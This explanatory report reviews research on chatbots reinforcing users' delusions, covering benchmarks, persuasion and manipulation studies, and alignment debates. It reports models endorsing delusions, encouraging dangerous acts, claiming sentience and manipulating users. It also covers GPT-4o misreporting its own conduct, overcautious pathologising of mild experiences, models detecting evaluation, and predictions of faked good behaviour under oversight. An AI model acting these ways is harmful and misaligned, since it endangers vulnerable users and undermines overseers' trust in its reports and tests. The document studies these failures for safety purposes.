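Outsiders had started testing chatbots for this problem a few months earlier, mostly with invented users. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) introduced psychosis-bench, a set of 16 scenarios in which someone begins with an everyday task and drifts into a delusion. The test scores each model on whether it confirms the delusion, helps with harmful plans and offers any safety advice. According to Clegg, Anthropic's Claude 4 did best and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did worst on all three.

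The researcher who borrowed grading criteria from a psychosis treatment manual ran a similar test in August 2025. xAI's Grok 4 played nine increasingly deluded people in 12-message conversations with eleven models and graded the replies. GPT-5 did much better than GPT-4o. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, did worst, and encouraged a user's plan to jump off a mountain to see whether he could fly.

These tests showed that models differ a lot, but the rankings depended heavily on the simulated user. Claude Sonnet 4 handled the nine characters well but did poorly on Spiral-Bench, another simulated test from the same month.

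### One delusion, five models

*“AI Psychosis” in Context* (Nicholls et al., April 2026) removed that source of variation by giving every model the same conversation. In September 2025, a few weeks before OpenAI announced its improvements, a researcher played "Lee", a depressed and withdrawn man, in a chat with GPT-5 on ordinary ChatGPT. Over 116 turns, or about 30,000 tokens (words and pieces of words), Lee came to believe that reality is a computer simulation that he could edit. By the end, the chatbot had taken the name Anima, claimed to be developing consciousness and was helping Lee keep a log of evidence.

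The researchers then sent five models new messages from Lee, preceded by none of this conversation, its first 50 turns or all of it. In some messages, Lee wanted to stop his medication, hide his beliefs from his psychiatrist or cut off his family. The researchers tested 12 messages at all three lengths and four more only after the full conversation, because they wouldn't have made sense otherwise. In total, they collected 200 replies.

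Raters who did not know which model wrote a reply scored it from 0 to 3 on ten behaviours. The risk score averages four of these: accepting the delusion, adding to it, advising the user to act on it, and making misleading claims about the AI. The safety score averages another four: challenging the delusion, showing concern, calming the user, and pointing to outside help.

| Model | Risk | Safety |
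|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.91 | 0.33 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.60 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o | 1.51 | 0.37 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.26 | 2.41 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.12 | 2.35 |

The models fell into two clear groups, and longer conversations generally made one group riskier and the other safer. GPT-4o's risk score rose from 0.77 with no history to 1.50 after 50 turns and 2.12 after all 116. Gemini's rose from 0.90 to 2.08. Grok's was already 1.65 with no history, and the effect of context on it fell just short of statistical significance. In the safer group, GPT-5.2's safety score rose from 1.71 to 2.71 after 50 turns. Claude's rose from 1.96 to 2.79, then slipped to 2.47 after the full conversation.

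The three riskier models failed in different ways. GPT-4o mostly accepted Lee's claims. When he described his reflection as a malevolent being, it suggested that he contact a paranormal investigator. Grok added to his story. In reply to the same message, it told him to drive an iron nail through the mirror while reciting Psalm 91 backwards.

Gemini encouraged Lee to stay safe while going along with his delusion. It urged him to keep taking his mood stabilisers, saying they protected his ability to catalogue glitches in the simulation. When he described suicide as moving on to a new phase, it argued that destroying his body would only take him "offline". Its case for staying alive depended on the rules of an imaginary world, and Lee could decide at any moment that Gemini had misunderstood them. This made its arguments a poor safeguard, even though they favoured medication and opposed suicide.

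Claude occasionally did the same. In one reply to the full conversation, it told Lee that his awakening was real but warned him not to recruit followers.

The safer models usually took responsibility for the earlier replies, although they had not written them, and explained why they were now answering differently. GPT-5.2 refused to write Lee's family a letter announcing the simulation and instead drafted one in which he told them he was frightened and needed help. Nicholls and colleagues think taking responsibility for earlier replies may stop a user from feeling betrayed, but their study included no real users.

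The study covers one delusion and one long conversation, and a single person rated 135 of the 195 scored replies. The researchers also took only one reply per message, although a model can answer the same message differently each time. As a check, they repeated two cases five more times each. Claude's stance did not change, while Grok affirmed Lee's wish to die in four replies and hedged in the fifth.

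### Noticing too late, or too early

A model that eventually recognises a delusion may have spent weeks encouraging it. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) measured how long recognition takes. They sent 15 models the same 30 messages, one for each day of a month, from a stressed, isolated man who is sleeping badly and becoming suspicious of technology, including the chatbot. Four psychology students rated every reply on a scale from naive engagement to a stable clinical view of what was happening to him.

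Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 first described his experiences in clinical terms on days 5 and 6. GPT-5.1 Instant first did so on day 7, but not consistently until day 21. Neither version of GPT-5.1 ever suggested that he take a break from talking to it. Six models, including GPT-4o, took at least three weeks. Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and two versions of Gemini 2.5 never described his experiences that way.

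This result contrasts with psychosis-bench, where Claude 4 ranked first. The two tests measure different things, and a model can decline to confirm a delusion in a short scenario yet miss one that builds up slowly.

Claude Haiku 4.5 was the quickest to raise the possibility of illness, on day 3, and it advised the man to stop or limit his use of chatbots on 28 of the 30 days. Sterna and colleagues also count this as a failure, because the model treated mild experiences as a medical matter and then tried to end the relationship. The man was scripted to keep sending messages, but a real person who received that answer on day 3 might well have closed the window and tried another chatbot.

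A chatbot that treated every user as ill would score well on most of these tests, because every user in them is in trouble. A fair test would also include the novelist and the religious believer, and a model would lose points for sending them to a doctor.

### Replaying real conversations

DelusionEval (Moore and colleagues, August 2026) uses real conversations rather than invented users. Its 589 excerpts, most about 20 messages long, come from 18 of the people who gave researchers their chat logs after a delusional episode. The tested model reads the conversation up to one of the user's messages and writes a reply, which GPT-5.1 scores for a particular behaviour. The researchers then replace that reply with the original chatbot's and move on to the user's next message.

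The table shows three of the 16 behaviours for some of the models tested. Each figure is the percentage of replies that showed the behaviour, in stretches of conversation chosen because the original chatbot had shown it.

| Model | Endorses a delusion | Presents itself as sentient | Discourages self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original replies | 85.4 | 81.1 | 28.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 18.5 | 18.1 | 16.6 |
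| GPT-4o | 36.7 | 45.4 | 30.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2 | 13.9 | 70.0 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.2 | 9.7 | 69.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.9 | 24.2 | 52.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3 | 27.3 | 47.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1 | 50.2 | 37.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 61.9 | 57.1 | 33.7 |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3 | 66.2 | 37.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9.0 | 10.9 | 5.7 |

Every model endorsed delusions less often than the original chatbots had, but this comparison makes them look better than they are. The researchers picked these stretches because the original replies were bad, so even the same model would look better on a second attempt. GPT-4o wrote nearly two-thirds of the originals, and when it answered the same messages again, its endorsement rate was 36.7% instead of 85.4%. The original product's system prompts and stored memories, which the replay lacks, may also have made the original replies worse.

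GPT-4o's second attempt is therefore the fairer baseline. GPT-5.4 almost never endorses delusions, and the Claude models do so about a third as often as GPT-4o did on that attempt. Gemini 3.1 Pro is barely better than that baseline, and Grok 4.20 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite are considerably worse than it, although OpenAI has since retired GPT-4o.

Newer models, larger models and longer reasoning have not consistently produced better results. GPT-4o did worse than the older GPT-4 Turbo, and GPT-5.4 Mini did slightly better on delusions than the full GPT-5.4. When GPT-5.4 reasoned at length before answering, its rate across the four delusion-related behaviours fell by 2.6 percentage points, a difference the researchers could not distinguish from no change.

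A model's reasoning can even help it justify a harmful reply. A large Qwen model, from the Chinese company Alibaba, often reasoned that the conversation was creative writing or role-play and that its reply was therefore within the rules. In one case, its reasoning concluded that it shouldn't claim to be sentient in a scientific sense but could be "alive" within the story. It then told a user that travelling the world with her was the mission it was born for. Nicholls and colleagues found that Grok's reasoning also sometimes noted that the user seemed to be role-playing, but Grok never asked the user whether this was true. Asking wouldn't get in the way of a novelist, who could simply confirm that the conversation was fiction.

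The small Qwen model rarely endorsed a delusion, but it discouraged self-harm in only 5.7% of replies. Judging a model by one column of the results can therefore mislead, because a bland model can avoid every listed fault and still be no use to someone in danger.

The same distinction helps explain how OpenAI could report over 95% reliability in long conversations about self-harm while GPT-5.4, a later model, failed to discourage self-harm in 30% of its replies in DelusionEval. OpenAI's safety tests generally check that a reply does not break the company's rules, which is separate from, and less demanding than, discouraging self-harm. GPT-5.4 met that standard in DelusionEval too, since it never encouraged or facilitated self-harm in the main test.

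Even so, 100% would not be the ideal score. DelusionEval scores every reply in a stretch, so a chatbot that urges someone to call a friend and then listens in its next reply may be marked as failing on the second. The self-harm stretches also come from only six people.

### Why more context helps in one test and hurts in another

GPT-5.4's rate of failing to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1% when it received 350 earlier messages. Its delusional behaviour also became more common. This looks like the reverse of what Nicholls and colleagues found for GPT-5.2, an earlier OpenAI model.

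One explanation is that the two tests start from different places. With no history, the models in the Nicholls study received a single strange message, which someone could have written for innocent reasons. GPT-5.2 treated Lee's talk of administrator access to the simulation as a metaphor and offered to help him turn it into a creative manifesto. Fifty turns of conversation gave a careful model more evidence about Lee. With messages showing his isolation, odd perceptions and growing certainty in its context, GPT-5.2 refused to help him design experiments on reality.

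In DelusionEval, the model usually has some of that evidence from the start, because most replies come after several messages of an obviously troubled conversation. Another 350 messages are unlikely to make it much clearer that the user needs help, but they add many examples of a chatbot playing along. These examples appear to the model as its own earlier replies, and it may continue the pattern, as the chatbots in Mehta and colleagues' analysis did.

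On this account, early context helps a good model recognize that something is wrong, and later context mostly makes it less safe. The Nicholls results fit this reasonably well. Nearly all of the improvement in the two safer models came in the first 50 turns. Over the next 66, GPT-5.2 levelled off and Claude's safety score fell a little. But these results come from one conversation, and its later turns were also stranger and more intimate, so length may not explain the change.

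DelusionEval's two failure rates come from partly different conversations, and people who talk for longer may be harder to help. Many conversations did not have 350 earlier messages to add, so the researchers dropped them from the longer test but kept them in the shorter one. For some behaviours, including discouraging violence, they repeated the analysis using the same conversations throughout. They also fitted a statistical model that controlled for how often the chatbot had already shown the behaviour. In it, each additional 100 messages was associated with about four percentage points more delusional behaviour and four points less discouragement of harm.

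Those effects are moderate, but the conversations that worry clinicians are very long. Allan Brooks's three-week exchange with ChatGPT was many times longer than any in these tests, so guardrails that work for 116 turns may still fail in a conversation of that length.

### Results from newer models

OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's default models in August 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports the share of the new models' replies that followed OpenAI's policies in conversations with simulated users, whose messages adapted to those replies.

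| Model | Mental health | Emotional reliance | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 98.4% | 98.7% | 81.6% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant (June update) | 99.1% | 98.9% | 96.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.1% | 96.1% | 90.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 97.7% | 96.5% | 91.1% |

GPT-5.6 Sol broke the rules in 9.9% of its replies about self-harm, three times as often as the model it replaced. OpenAI acknowledged that the increase was statistically significant, but released the model because undesirable replies had not increased in its trials with real users. It said it would investigate why the two results differed.

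Either result could be misleading. The simulated users are deliberately difficult, and OpenAI says the error rates do not represent ordinary use. But dangerous conversations are so rare among real users that a trial could easily miss a change in how the model handles them. OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing the drop. The drop is also a reminder that a guardrail built through post-training can weaken when the company trains the next model, even if nobody intended to change it.

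OpenAI says that a later model, GPT-6 Astra, responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to challenging requests, including in serious cases where the danger comes from the wider context rather than an explicit request. That should help with a user like Lee. But the comparison concerns how the model handles unsafe requests, and many deluded users never make one because they only want someone to agree with them.

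*K-Bench* (September 2026), the broadest recent comparison, tested 33 models in 125 configurations on 200 simulated conversations about suicide, self-harm, domestic violence and substance misuse, with some harmless ones mixed in. It did not cover delusions. The leading models scored above 95 on its combined measure of risk. Instructions to behave like a therapist mainly helped the weaker models, and extra reasoning did not improve results on average, much as in DelusionEval. The researchers keep the test material secret so that developers can't train their models to pass it.

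High scores on suicide tests are encouraging, but they may not carry over to delusions. Developers have trained models for years on familiar signals such as the mention of an overdose. A user who feels wonderful and believes they have discovered the structure of the universe doesn't give the model a familiar signal.

### What a good score leaves out

Testing with simulated users is cheap and repeatable, and can expose a dangerous reply before a real person receives it. But an AI playing a deluded person has no real belief to change, and it gets worse when instructed to, so the test can't show whether a gentle answer would have worked better than a blunt one. *K-Bench* reports that its synthetic conversations overlap substantially with real ones, which suggests that they read realistically but is little evidence of how a person would react. *SimAI* (2026), which bases its simulated vulnerable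 users on psychological theory, leaves to future work whether its safety findings hold when experts play the user or in real conversations.

AI judges can score thousands of replies, but with some loss of accuracy. The method behind DelusionEval matched human verdicts about 78% of the time, while K-Bench's judge matched clinicians on 94.2% of its items. The gap may exist because delusion is harder to judge than suicide risk, or because K-Bench's questions are easier.

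How well guardrails appear to work depends heavily on what the grader reads. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) tested four models in 157,054 simulated exchanges covering psychosis and five other conditions. A small version of GPT-5 judged that 37% of the replies it classified made further harm more likely. It was given a description of the scenario but not the earlier conversation, so its ratings could not reflect whether a warm reply followed repeated warnings or prolonged flattery. GPT-5 also wrote the scenarios and was one of the four models tested.

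Human judges can be unreliable too. Sterna and colleagues' four raters at first barely agreed on whether a model had told the user to step away, scoring 0.17 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some had counted any mention of a therapist as doing so. After the researchers wrote a stricter definition, two coders agreed on 95.3% of a sample of the replies. Clearer definitions might also reduce some of the disagreement among OpenAI's clinicians, but the rest may be real disagreement about how to treat people.

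When a test replays real conversations with a new model, the users' messages stay the same whatever the model says. If the new model tells a woman that it is not in love with her, her next message is still the one she wrote to a chatbot that said it was. The test therefore can't measure whether a model would change the direction of a conversation or drive the user away. It also makes the model continue from replies it might never have written. This also happens in real products, when a company updates a model or a router switches models mid-conversation, but a cautious model that started the conversation itself might never have reached that point.

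Economides, Sacher and colleagues (2026), in *Psychological Competence as a Missing Dimension in AI Evaluation*, argue that all such tests examine what a model says and neglect how the conversation affects the person. A safe and accurate reply can leave the user better able to think, or it can leave them reliant on the model's next reply. They propose using expert panels and psychological questionnaires to follow users over time, but their paper is conceptual and reports no measurements.

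Kirgis and colleagues point out that people outside the companies know very little about how chatbots affect the beliefs and mental health of hundreds of millions of users. Claude Opus 4.5 was the warmest model in the Nicholls study and one of the safest, but its warmth might make a frightened user either more willing to accept a correction or more attached to the chatbot. No one knows how many users call the number a chatbot gives them, or how many open Grok instead.

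## Would the same guardrails hold in an AGI?

An AGI would be better than today's chatbots at noticing that a user is in trouble, and at convincing that user of something false. Newer and larger models have not become steadily safer on their own, so an AGI's safety would depend largely on what its developer trained it to do. Some existing guardrails would probably work better in an AGI, but others would weaken, especially those that rely on users to catch its mistakes.

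### What greater capability changes

An AGI would, by definition, match people at most intellectual tasks, so it should notice most of what a good clinician would notice in the same messages. That would reduce false alarms. In the earlier example of a million users, only about 6% of the test's flags were right. For half to be right, the test could wrongly flag at most about one in 1,600 users who were not at risk. A system that reliably recognised fiction, prayer and jokes might manage this. But it would still have only the user's side of the story, and greater intelligence would not settle disagreements among clinicians about what makes a good reply.

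A more capable system should also be better at checking claims. *Gemini 4 Argon*, a review by the commentator thezvi, relays Google's report that this model makes things up less than a third as often as a predecessor. Its successor, Carbon, made roughly half as many unsupported claims as Argon in Google's own tests, according to Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors* (2026). But Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) notes that Carbon led an independent test of knowledge and invented answers with a score of only 54, on a scale from −100 to +100. Better fact-checking would help an amateur mathematician much more than a man who thinks his neighbours are poisoning him, because reference works have no information about his neighbours.

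The original ChatGPT could take account of about 3,000 words, while some current models can already handle more than a million tokens. Nicholls and colleagues argue that AI-associated delusions could not have taken their present form without this growth in memory, since the early chatbot lost track of the conversation after a handful of exchanges. An AGI that remembered years of conversation could notice that someone was writing very differently from how they wrote last spring. It could also keep a shared delusion going for years, and starting a new conversation would no longer give the user a response unaffected by earlier ones.

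Today's chatbots mostly wait for the user to write, but an AGI might start conversations itself. Cochinescu predicts that this would make people more likely to see a mind in the system, because unprompted action seems to need an inner source. The existing evidence doesn't support this, since characters in an earlier virtual-world study were no more believable when they acted on their own motives. Cochinescu expects private text conversations to be different but has not yet tested this. Whether or not users see a mind in it, a system that writes first could ask Eugene Torres whether he had slept, or draw him back into the story after he had stepped away.

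A system that acts can also do more harm than one that only talks. An agent with a manic user's credit card can buy him a ticket to Iceland, while a chatbot can only encourage him to go. But the purchase at least gives developers a definite place for a guardrail. The agent can wait until the next morning and ask the user to confirm before it spends a large sum, whatever he believes.

### Why a reliable system's mistakes are hard to resist

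Suppose a system answers yes-or-no questions correctly 19 times in 20, whichever answer is true. A user who is 50% confident in an answer has odds of 1 to 1. If the system gives that answer, it multiplies the odds by 19, which raises the user's confidence to 95%. If a second system with the same record independently gives the same answer, the odds become 361 to 1, or 99.7%.

The user has reasoned correctly at each step. But one in 20 of the first system's answers is wrong, and the user will be as confident in that one as in the other 19.

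Friends and relatives would also find it harder to correct the error. Suppose a friend who is right four times in five disagrees with the system. That divides the odds that the system is right by four, leaving the user 83% sure of it. A second such friend, judging independently, would lower this to 54%, and a third would lower it to 23%, at which point the user would think the system was probably wrong. If the system were right only 12 times in 20, one such friend would be enough to lead the user to that conclusion.

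The less reliable system would give eight times as many wrong answers, so the more reliable one would probably still mislead fewer people overall. But the people it did mislead would be less likely to find out. Eliot wants AGI designed so that people do not treat it as an oracle. A permanent notice that the system can make mistakes would do little to achieve that, because users would see how rarely it made them.

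Two reasoning errors could make this much worse. The first is counting repetition as new evidence. If a system makes the same mistake every time, asking it again adds no evidence, so the user should stay 95% confident. A user who treats four of its answers as independent will instead reach odds of 130,000 to 1.

That error can make even very strange beliefs seem well supported. If someone gives himself a one-in-a-million chance of having a cosmic mission, a single assertion that he has one should raise his estimate to only 19 in a million, but five independent assertions should raise it to 71%. A chatbot can easily supply five assertions in an evening, but they are not independent. Allan Brooks kept asking ChatGPT for reality checks, but he needed an opinion from another source.

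Another chatbot is not always an independent source either. Gemini helped Brooks because it had not taken part in the conversation. When New York Times journalists tested whether Gemini could slip into the same kind of delusional exchange, it did, as *AI Induced Psychosis* recounts. (This is an essay from August 2025 on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and is separate from the LessWrong post of the same name.)

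The second error is to trust a system on one subject because it has been reliable on another. A system may have a good record on tax returns and computer code, but that record is no evidence that it knows why the user was born, and its answer to that question is no better than a guess. A useful guardrail would therefore have the system say when it has no special knowledge, and tell the user that its tenth answer is based on the same evidence as its first.

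### What makes an AI persuasive

People can change their minds when they talk to an AI for reasons other than trust. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) tested whether AI is more persuasive than skilled humans because it can fit more checkable claims into a conversation. The number of claims predicted how far people's attitudes moved, for both human and AI persuaders, and seemed to explain much of the AI's advantage.

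The number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well than the total number of claims, so the researchers suggest that the number of claims matters whether or not they are true. But accurate claims alone still explained 75% of the variation. Persuaders who make more claims presumably also make a larger number of accurate ones, so the two effects are hard to separate.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) provides better evidence about cause, because the researchers randomly assigned models' instructions on how to persuade. Instructions that led models to make more claims tended to make them more persuasive. When told to rely on information, GPT-4.5 and a March 2025 version of GPT-4o added more claims than an August 2024 version of GPT-4o did. But the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. A developer who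 rewarded persuasion could therefore accidentally make a model less truthful, much as rewarding approval can make a model sycophantic.

Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) studied manipulation more directly. According to IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Finds Gemini Can Shift People's Beliefs and Spending*, 10,101 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India took part. They either discussed public policy, personal finance or health with Gemini 3 Pro for at least five exchanges, or read information cards. The researchers also measured what participants did afterwards, such as signing a petition or investing part of a bonus in a fictional fund.

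When the researchers told Gemini to manipulate people, it used tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt in 30.3% of its replies. When they instead gave it a hidden goal but told it not to deceive anyone, the figure fell to 8.8%, yet some participants' beliefs still shifted measurably. Across the study, how often the model tried to manipulate people was a poor predictor of how well it succeeded. A detector that counts manipulative phrases could therefore miss the conversations that change people's minds the most.

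Gemini was most effective on finance and least effective on health. Participants found it less knowledgeable and less engaging on health, and the researchers suspect that its guardrails made its advice there cautious and repetitive. Being less effective is better for users if the advice is bad, but the same caution could make a chatbot useless for talking someone out of giving up medication.

A model that is able to persuade people also won't necessarily try to. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, tested whether models would try to talk people into harmful ideas. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 tried less than 10% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro had tried 35% of the time, and the newer Gemini 3 Pro hardly ever refused. The companies that made these models had comparable technology, so the difference probably reflects how they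 trained them.

### Dialogues that weaken conspiracy beliefs

AI can also persuade people out of false beliefs. *Just the Facts* (2026) cites 2024 experiments in which talking with an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by 0.79 and 1.15 standard deviations. Psychologists usually call 0.8 a large effect, and conspiracy beliefs have a reputation for being hard to change.

*Just the Facts* examined why the method works. The researchers varied the AI's instructions, and the effect shrank substantially only when they told it to persuade without factual evidence and arguments. Larger changes in belief were associated with factual argument rather than with rapport, storytelling or appeals to empathy. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, August 2026) extended the approach to theories about ongoing events.

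If people change their minds mainly because of facts, a developer can correct many false beliefs openly and has less need for a system that steers users gently with tactful questions while concealing its disagreement.

It is less clear that the method would work on delusions. People can use the public record to argue against a conspiracy theory about a public event, and the believer usually got the theory from other people. A delusion often concerns the believer's own life, and by definition it resists evidence. Brooks's belief was unusual because a second system could assess it on its merits. The results probably apply best to the early stage, when someone has a strange idea but has not yet organised their life around it.

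*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) found that AI can lead people into conspiracy beliefs as well as out of them. Better persuasion is therefore a guardrail only if the system is right and argues for what the evidence supports, rather than for what the user or somebody else wants.

### A preventable failure or a symptom?

Alignment is the effort to make AI systems act on the aims their developers intend. Researchers disagree about what chatbot delusions show about alignment, and therefore about whether success with today's models is any evidence about AGI.

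Nicholls and colleagues call the reinforcement of delusions a "preventable alignment failure". They argue that other developers should now meet the standard set by GPT-5.2 Instant and Claude Opus 4.5, which largely avoided it in their test. They suggest that training gave these safer models a stable character, and that the models therefore use a conversation as evidence about the user rather than as a guide to their own behavior.

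Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, reach a much more pessimistic conclusion. *AI Induced Psychosis* imagines a man, John, who agrees that it is harmful to tell a friend on the edge of psychosis that he is a genius, but does it anyway. It argues that nobody should give John great power, even if his friends were already vulnerable and he is pleasant to everyone else. The argument holds however many delusions chatbots cause, because it requires only a gap between what a model can say about good behaviour and what it does.

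On this view, training does not reliably instil the aims developers intend. It produces fragile approximations, which may look right until the system becomes much more capable or meets a new situation. Extra limits can suppress a visible fault such as flattery, but the cause remains and will produce faults elsewhere. The essay describes how OpenAI tried to fix GPT-4o in April 2025 by removing an instruction to match the user's "vibe" and telling the model to avoid flattery, yet reports of delusions continued for months.

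The study by Nicholls and colleagues provides some of the best evidence that a model can have relevant knowledge but fail to use it when a user needs it. Without any earlier conversation, Gemini 3 Pro warned Lee, the invented user, that seeing patterns others miss can be a sign of an approaching crisis. After the full conversation, it advised him not to tell his psychiatrist about his "awakening". When the researchers then revealed the test and asked Gemini to assess the conversation, it said that it had reinforced and systematised his delusions.

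GPT-4o is a less convincing example of John. Given the same chance to assess the conversation, it defended itself and said it had consistently promoted Lee's mental wellbeing. It might well have condemned such behaviour in the abstract, but it failed to recognise it in this conversation. It was also the model most closely linked to real cases.

The bias towards agreement that Shapira and colleagues found in some reward scores is a simpler explanation for much of the flattery. To that extent, the systems learned what developers trained them to do, and the mistake was in the reward. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that their complaint includes rewards that only approximate the real aim. But the distinction matters because developers can replace a bad reward, whereas nobody yet knows how to fix a system that learns the wrong aim from a good reward.

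Events since August 2025 support Nicholls and colleagues on the practical question. OpenAI took only about three months to go from GPT-5 Instant, which helped write Lee's delusional conversation, to GPT-5.2 Instant, which resisted it. But this improvement does not refute Yudkowsky and Soares, who expected companies to find ways of reducing the problem and said they would not be surprised to see it mostly solved.

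A better test is whether a fix extends to situations that developers did not prepare for. The evidence is mixed. All five models advised Lee to consult his prescriber before stopping his medication, a danger that the press had covered widely, but the three riskier models gave in when the situation was less familiar. Their medication advice therefore looks like a patch for a known danger. Claude Opus 4.5 did better. When Lee's sentences stopped making sense, it was the only model to treat this as a warning sign without any earlier conversation to go on. GPT-5.2 resisted nearly every delusional prompt, although its repeated phrases suggest that OpenAI had trained it on similar prompts. The rise in GPT-5.6 Sol's self-harm failures shows that a fix can weaken in the next model.

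Yudkowsky and Soares also predict that a sufficiently capable system will fake good behaviour because it detects that developers are watching. No one has shown that a chatbot behaves well in tests of delusion and then deliberately encourages delusions in private. But tests are becoming harder to trust. thezvi reports that Gemini 4 Argon is far more likely than its predecessors to recognise that it is being evaluated, though evidence conflicts on how much this affects the results. An AGI would presumably recognise a simulated patient easily.

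The evidence supports demanding better behaviour from every developer now, but it gives no good reason to assume that the same training will be enough later. Nicholls and colleagues warn that longer memory, more emotionally attuned companions and systems that act independently could each undermine the gains they found. They also suggest that a model acting on its own may draw on science fiction, where autonomous machines usually have inner lives, and present itself as conscious.

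If training cannot be fully trusted, outside limits matter more, but they have to suit a more capable system. A classifier built to detect declarations of love will not detect an AGI that misleads someone by selecting which true facts to tell them. Limits on what the system can do, such as the delay before a large purchase, depend much less on understanding its aims.

### One adviser for a billion people

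A guardrail that corrects beliefs is also a means of influence. The same system that talks a user out of a delusion could talk a billion users out of an unpopular opinion, and in both cases the users would feel they had been given good reasons. *Just the Facts* acknowledges that some conspiracies are real, so a guardrail trained to dispel conspiracy theories would sometimes encounter a user who had come across a real one before any reliable source had confirmed it.

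Mistakes are harder to notice when many people rely on the same system. Suppose a billion people consult separate human advisers who are each right 19 times in 20. On any question, about 5% of them get a wrong answer, and they can discover this by talking to the other 95%. If everyone instead consults one system with the same record, they all get the same wrong answer on one question in 20, and they can't discover the mistake by talking to each other.

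A system can also exert too much influence while saying only true things. Chandra and colleagues showed how a bot can select true facts to support the user's view, and a corrective bot could do the same to support its own. In their model, with five facts to choose from, at least one would support the bot's view 99% of the time if that view was right and 92% of the time if it was wrong. The supporting facts would therefore barely help a user tell whether the bot was right.

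To be honest, a corrective guardrail must therefore do more than avoid false statements. The system should say that it disagrees, include the best evidence against its own view, and make few enough claims for the user to check them. This will sometimes make it less persuasive, since much of the persuasion seems to come from making many claims. Some users will keep false beliefs that a more forceful system could have removed. That is a real drawback, but a system that may use any effective method to correct people will also use it when the system itself is wrong.

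The conflict is sharpest when someone is in danger. Gemini told Lee not to recruit followers, called this its "hard line as your partner" and asked him to accept the restriction. When he hinted at suicide, it said it needed him. Both messages pushed him towards safety but relied on an attachment that was part of the problem, and the same approach would have worked just as well for a harmful purpose. Claude's plea that Lee step away from the mirror and call someone was also emotional, but it directed him to people who could see him and form their own opinion.

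The objections about autonomy and influence are weak against a guardrail that only withholds agreement. The influence objection is stronger when the system argues with the user, and strongest when it chooses whichever argument will work best on that person. An AGI with years of memory of a user would be very good at choosing such arguments, so its developer should restrict that ability even when the aim is to help.

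### Google's threshold for harmful manipulation

In September 2025, Google DeepMind introduced a formal threshold for AI that is dangerously good at changing people's minds. It appears in the third version of the Frontier Safety Framework (Google DeepMind, 2025), which sets out how Google handles severe risks from its most capable models. The threshold is one of the framework's "critical capability levels", at which a model could contribute to severe harm unless Google adds protection.

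The threshold's current wording dates from version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April 2026. *Google raises security to level 2+* (Rijo, 2026) reports that this was still the newest edition that September. A model reaches the threshold if talking with it can "systematically and substantially change" what people believe and do in certain high-stakes situations, and if this would foreseeably cause severe harm on top of what would happen in a world without generative AI. Google labels the threshold exploratory, says research on the subject is at an early stage, and warns that it may change the definition substantially.

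This threshold would not cover most cases in which chatbots have reinforced delusions. Google classes harmful manipulation as a misuse risk, meaning that somebody deliberately uses the model to cause harm, but nobody set out to convince Torres that he lived in a false universe. The threshold also requires harm at a severe scale, which excludes harm to one person at a time, although many such cases could add up. Version 3.1 introduced lower "tracked" levels for significant but less than severe harm, though only for weapons and for risks connected with AI research and loss of human control. Google deals with other harms to users through separate policies.

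For models that reach the manipulation threshold, Google recommends stronger protection against theft or tampering (security level 2+). It judges that even stricter security would slow innovation too much, partly because manipulation causes harm relatively slowly and society can defend itself. That reasoning is plausible for a propaganda campaign, which journalists can expose, but weaker for private conversations that nobody else sees.

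Google DeepMind (2026) presented its manipulation experiments as a complement to the threshold. The experiments showed that Gemini 3 Pro could change some beliefs and choices, which is a much lower bar than severe harm. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) also assesses that model for harmful manipulation. In the summary that thezvi quotes, Google says it cannot rule out that Argon, without safeguards, is approaching its thresholds for cyberattacks, biological weapons and evading human oversight. The summary does not list manipulation among them.

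In April 2025, OpenAI stopped assessing models for persuasion and manipulation before release and said it would monitor for manipulation afterwards instead, according to iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection*. Monitoring can reveal a propaganda campaign run through many accounts, but it is much less likely to reveal a system that gives a billion people the same slightly slanted answer, because no single conversation would look unusual.

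## Who sets and checks the guardrails once a system is in use?

The company that builds a chatbot usually decides how to test its guardrails, whether a bad result should delay a release, and what to monitor afterwards. Legislators have added some duties, mostly for companion chatbots and mostly to prevent suicide. Much of the remaining checking happens through lawsuits, after someone has been harmed. The best-documented failure of this arrangement is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released in April 2025 and withdrew within days.

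### How the GPT-4o update got through

OpenAI revised GPT-4o's personality several times after launching it in May 2024. Each revision combined many post-training changes that staff had often tested separately. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the April 2025 version changed how the model used feedback, memory and recent data, and added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

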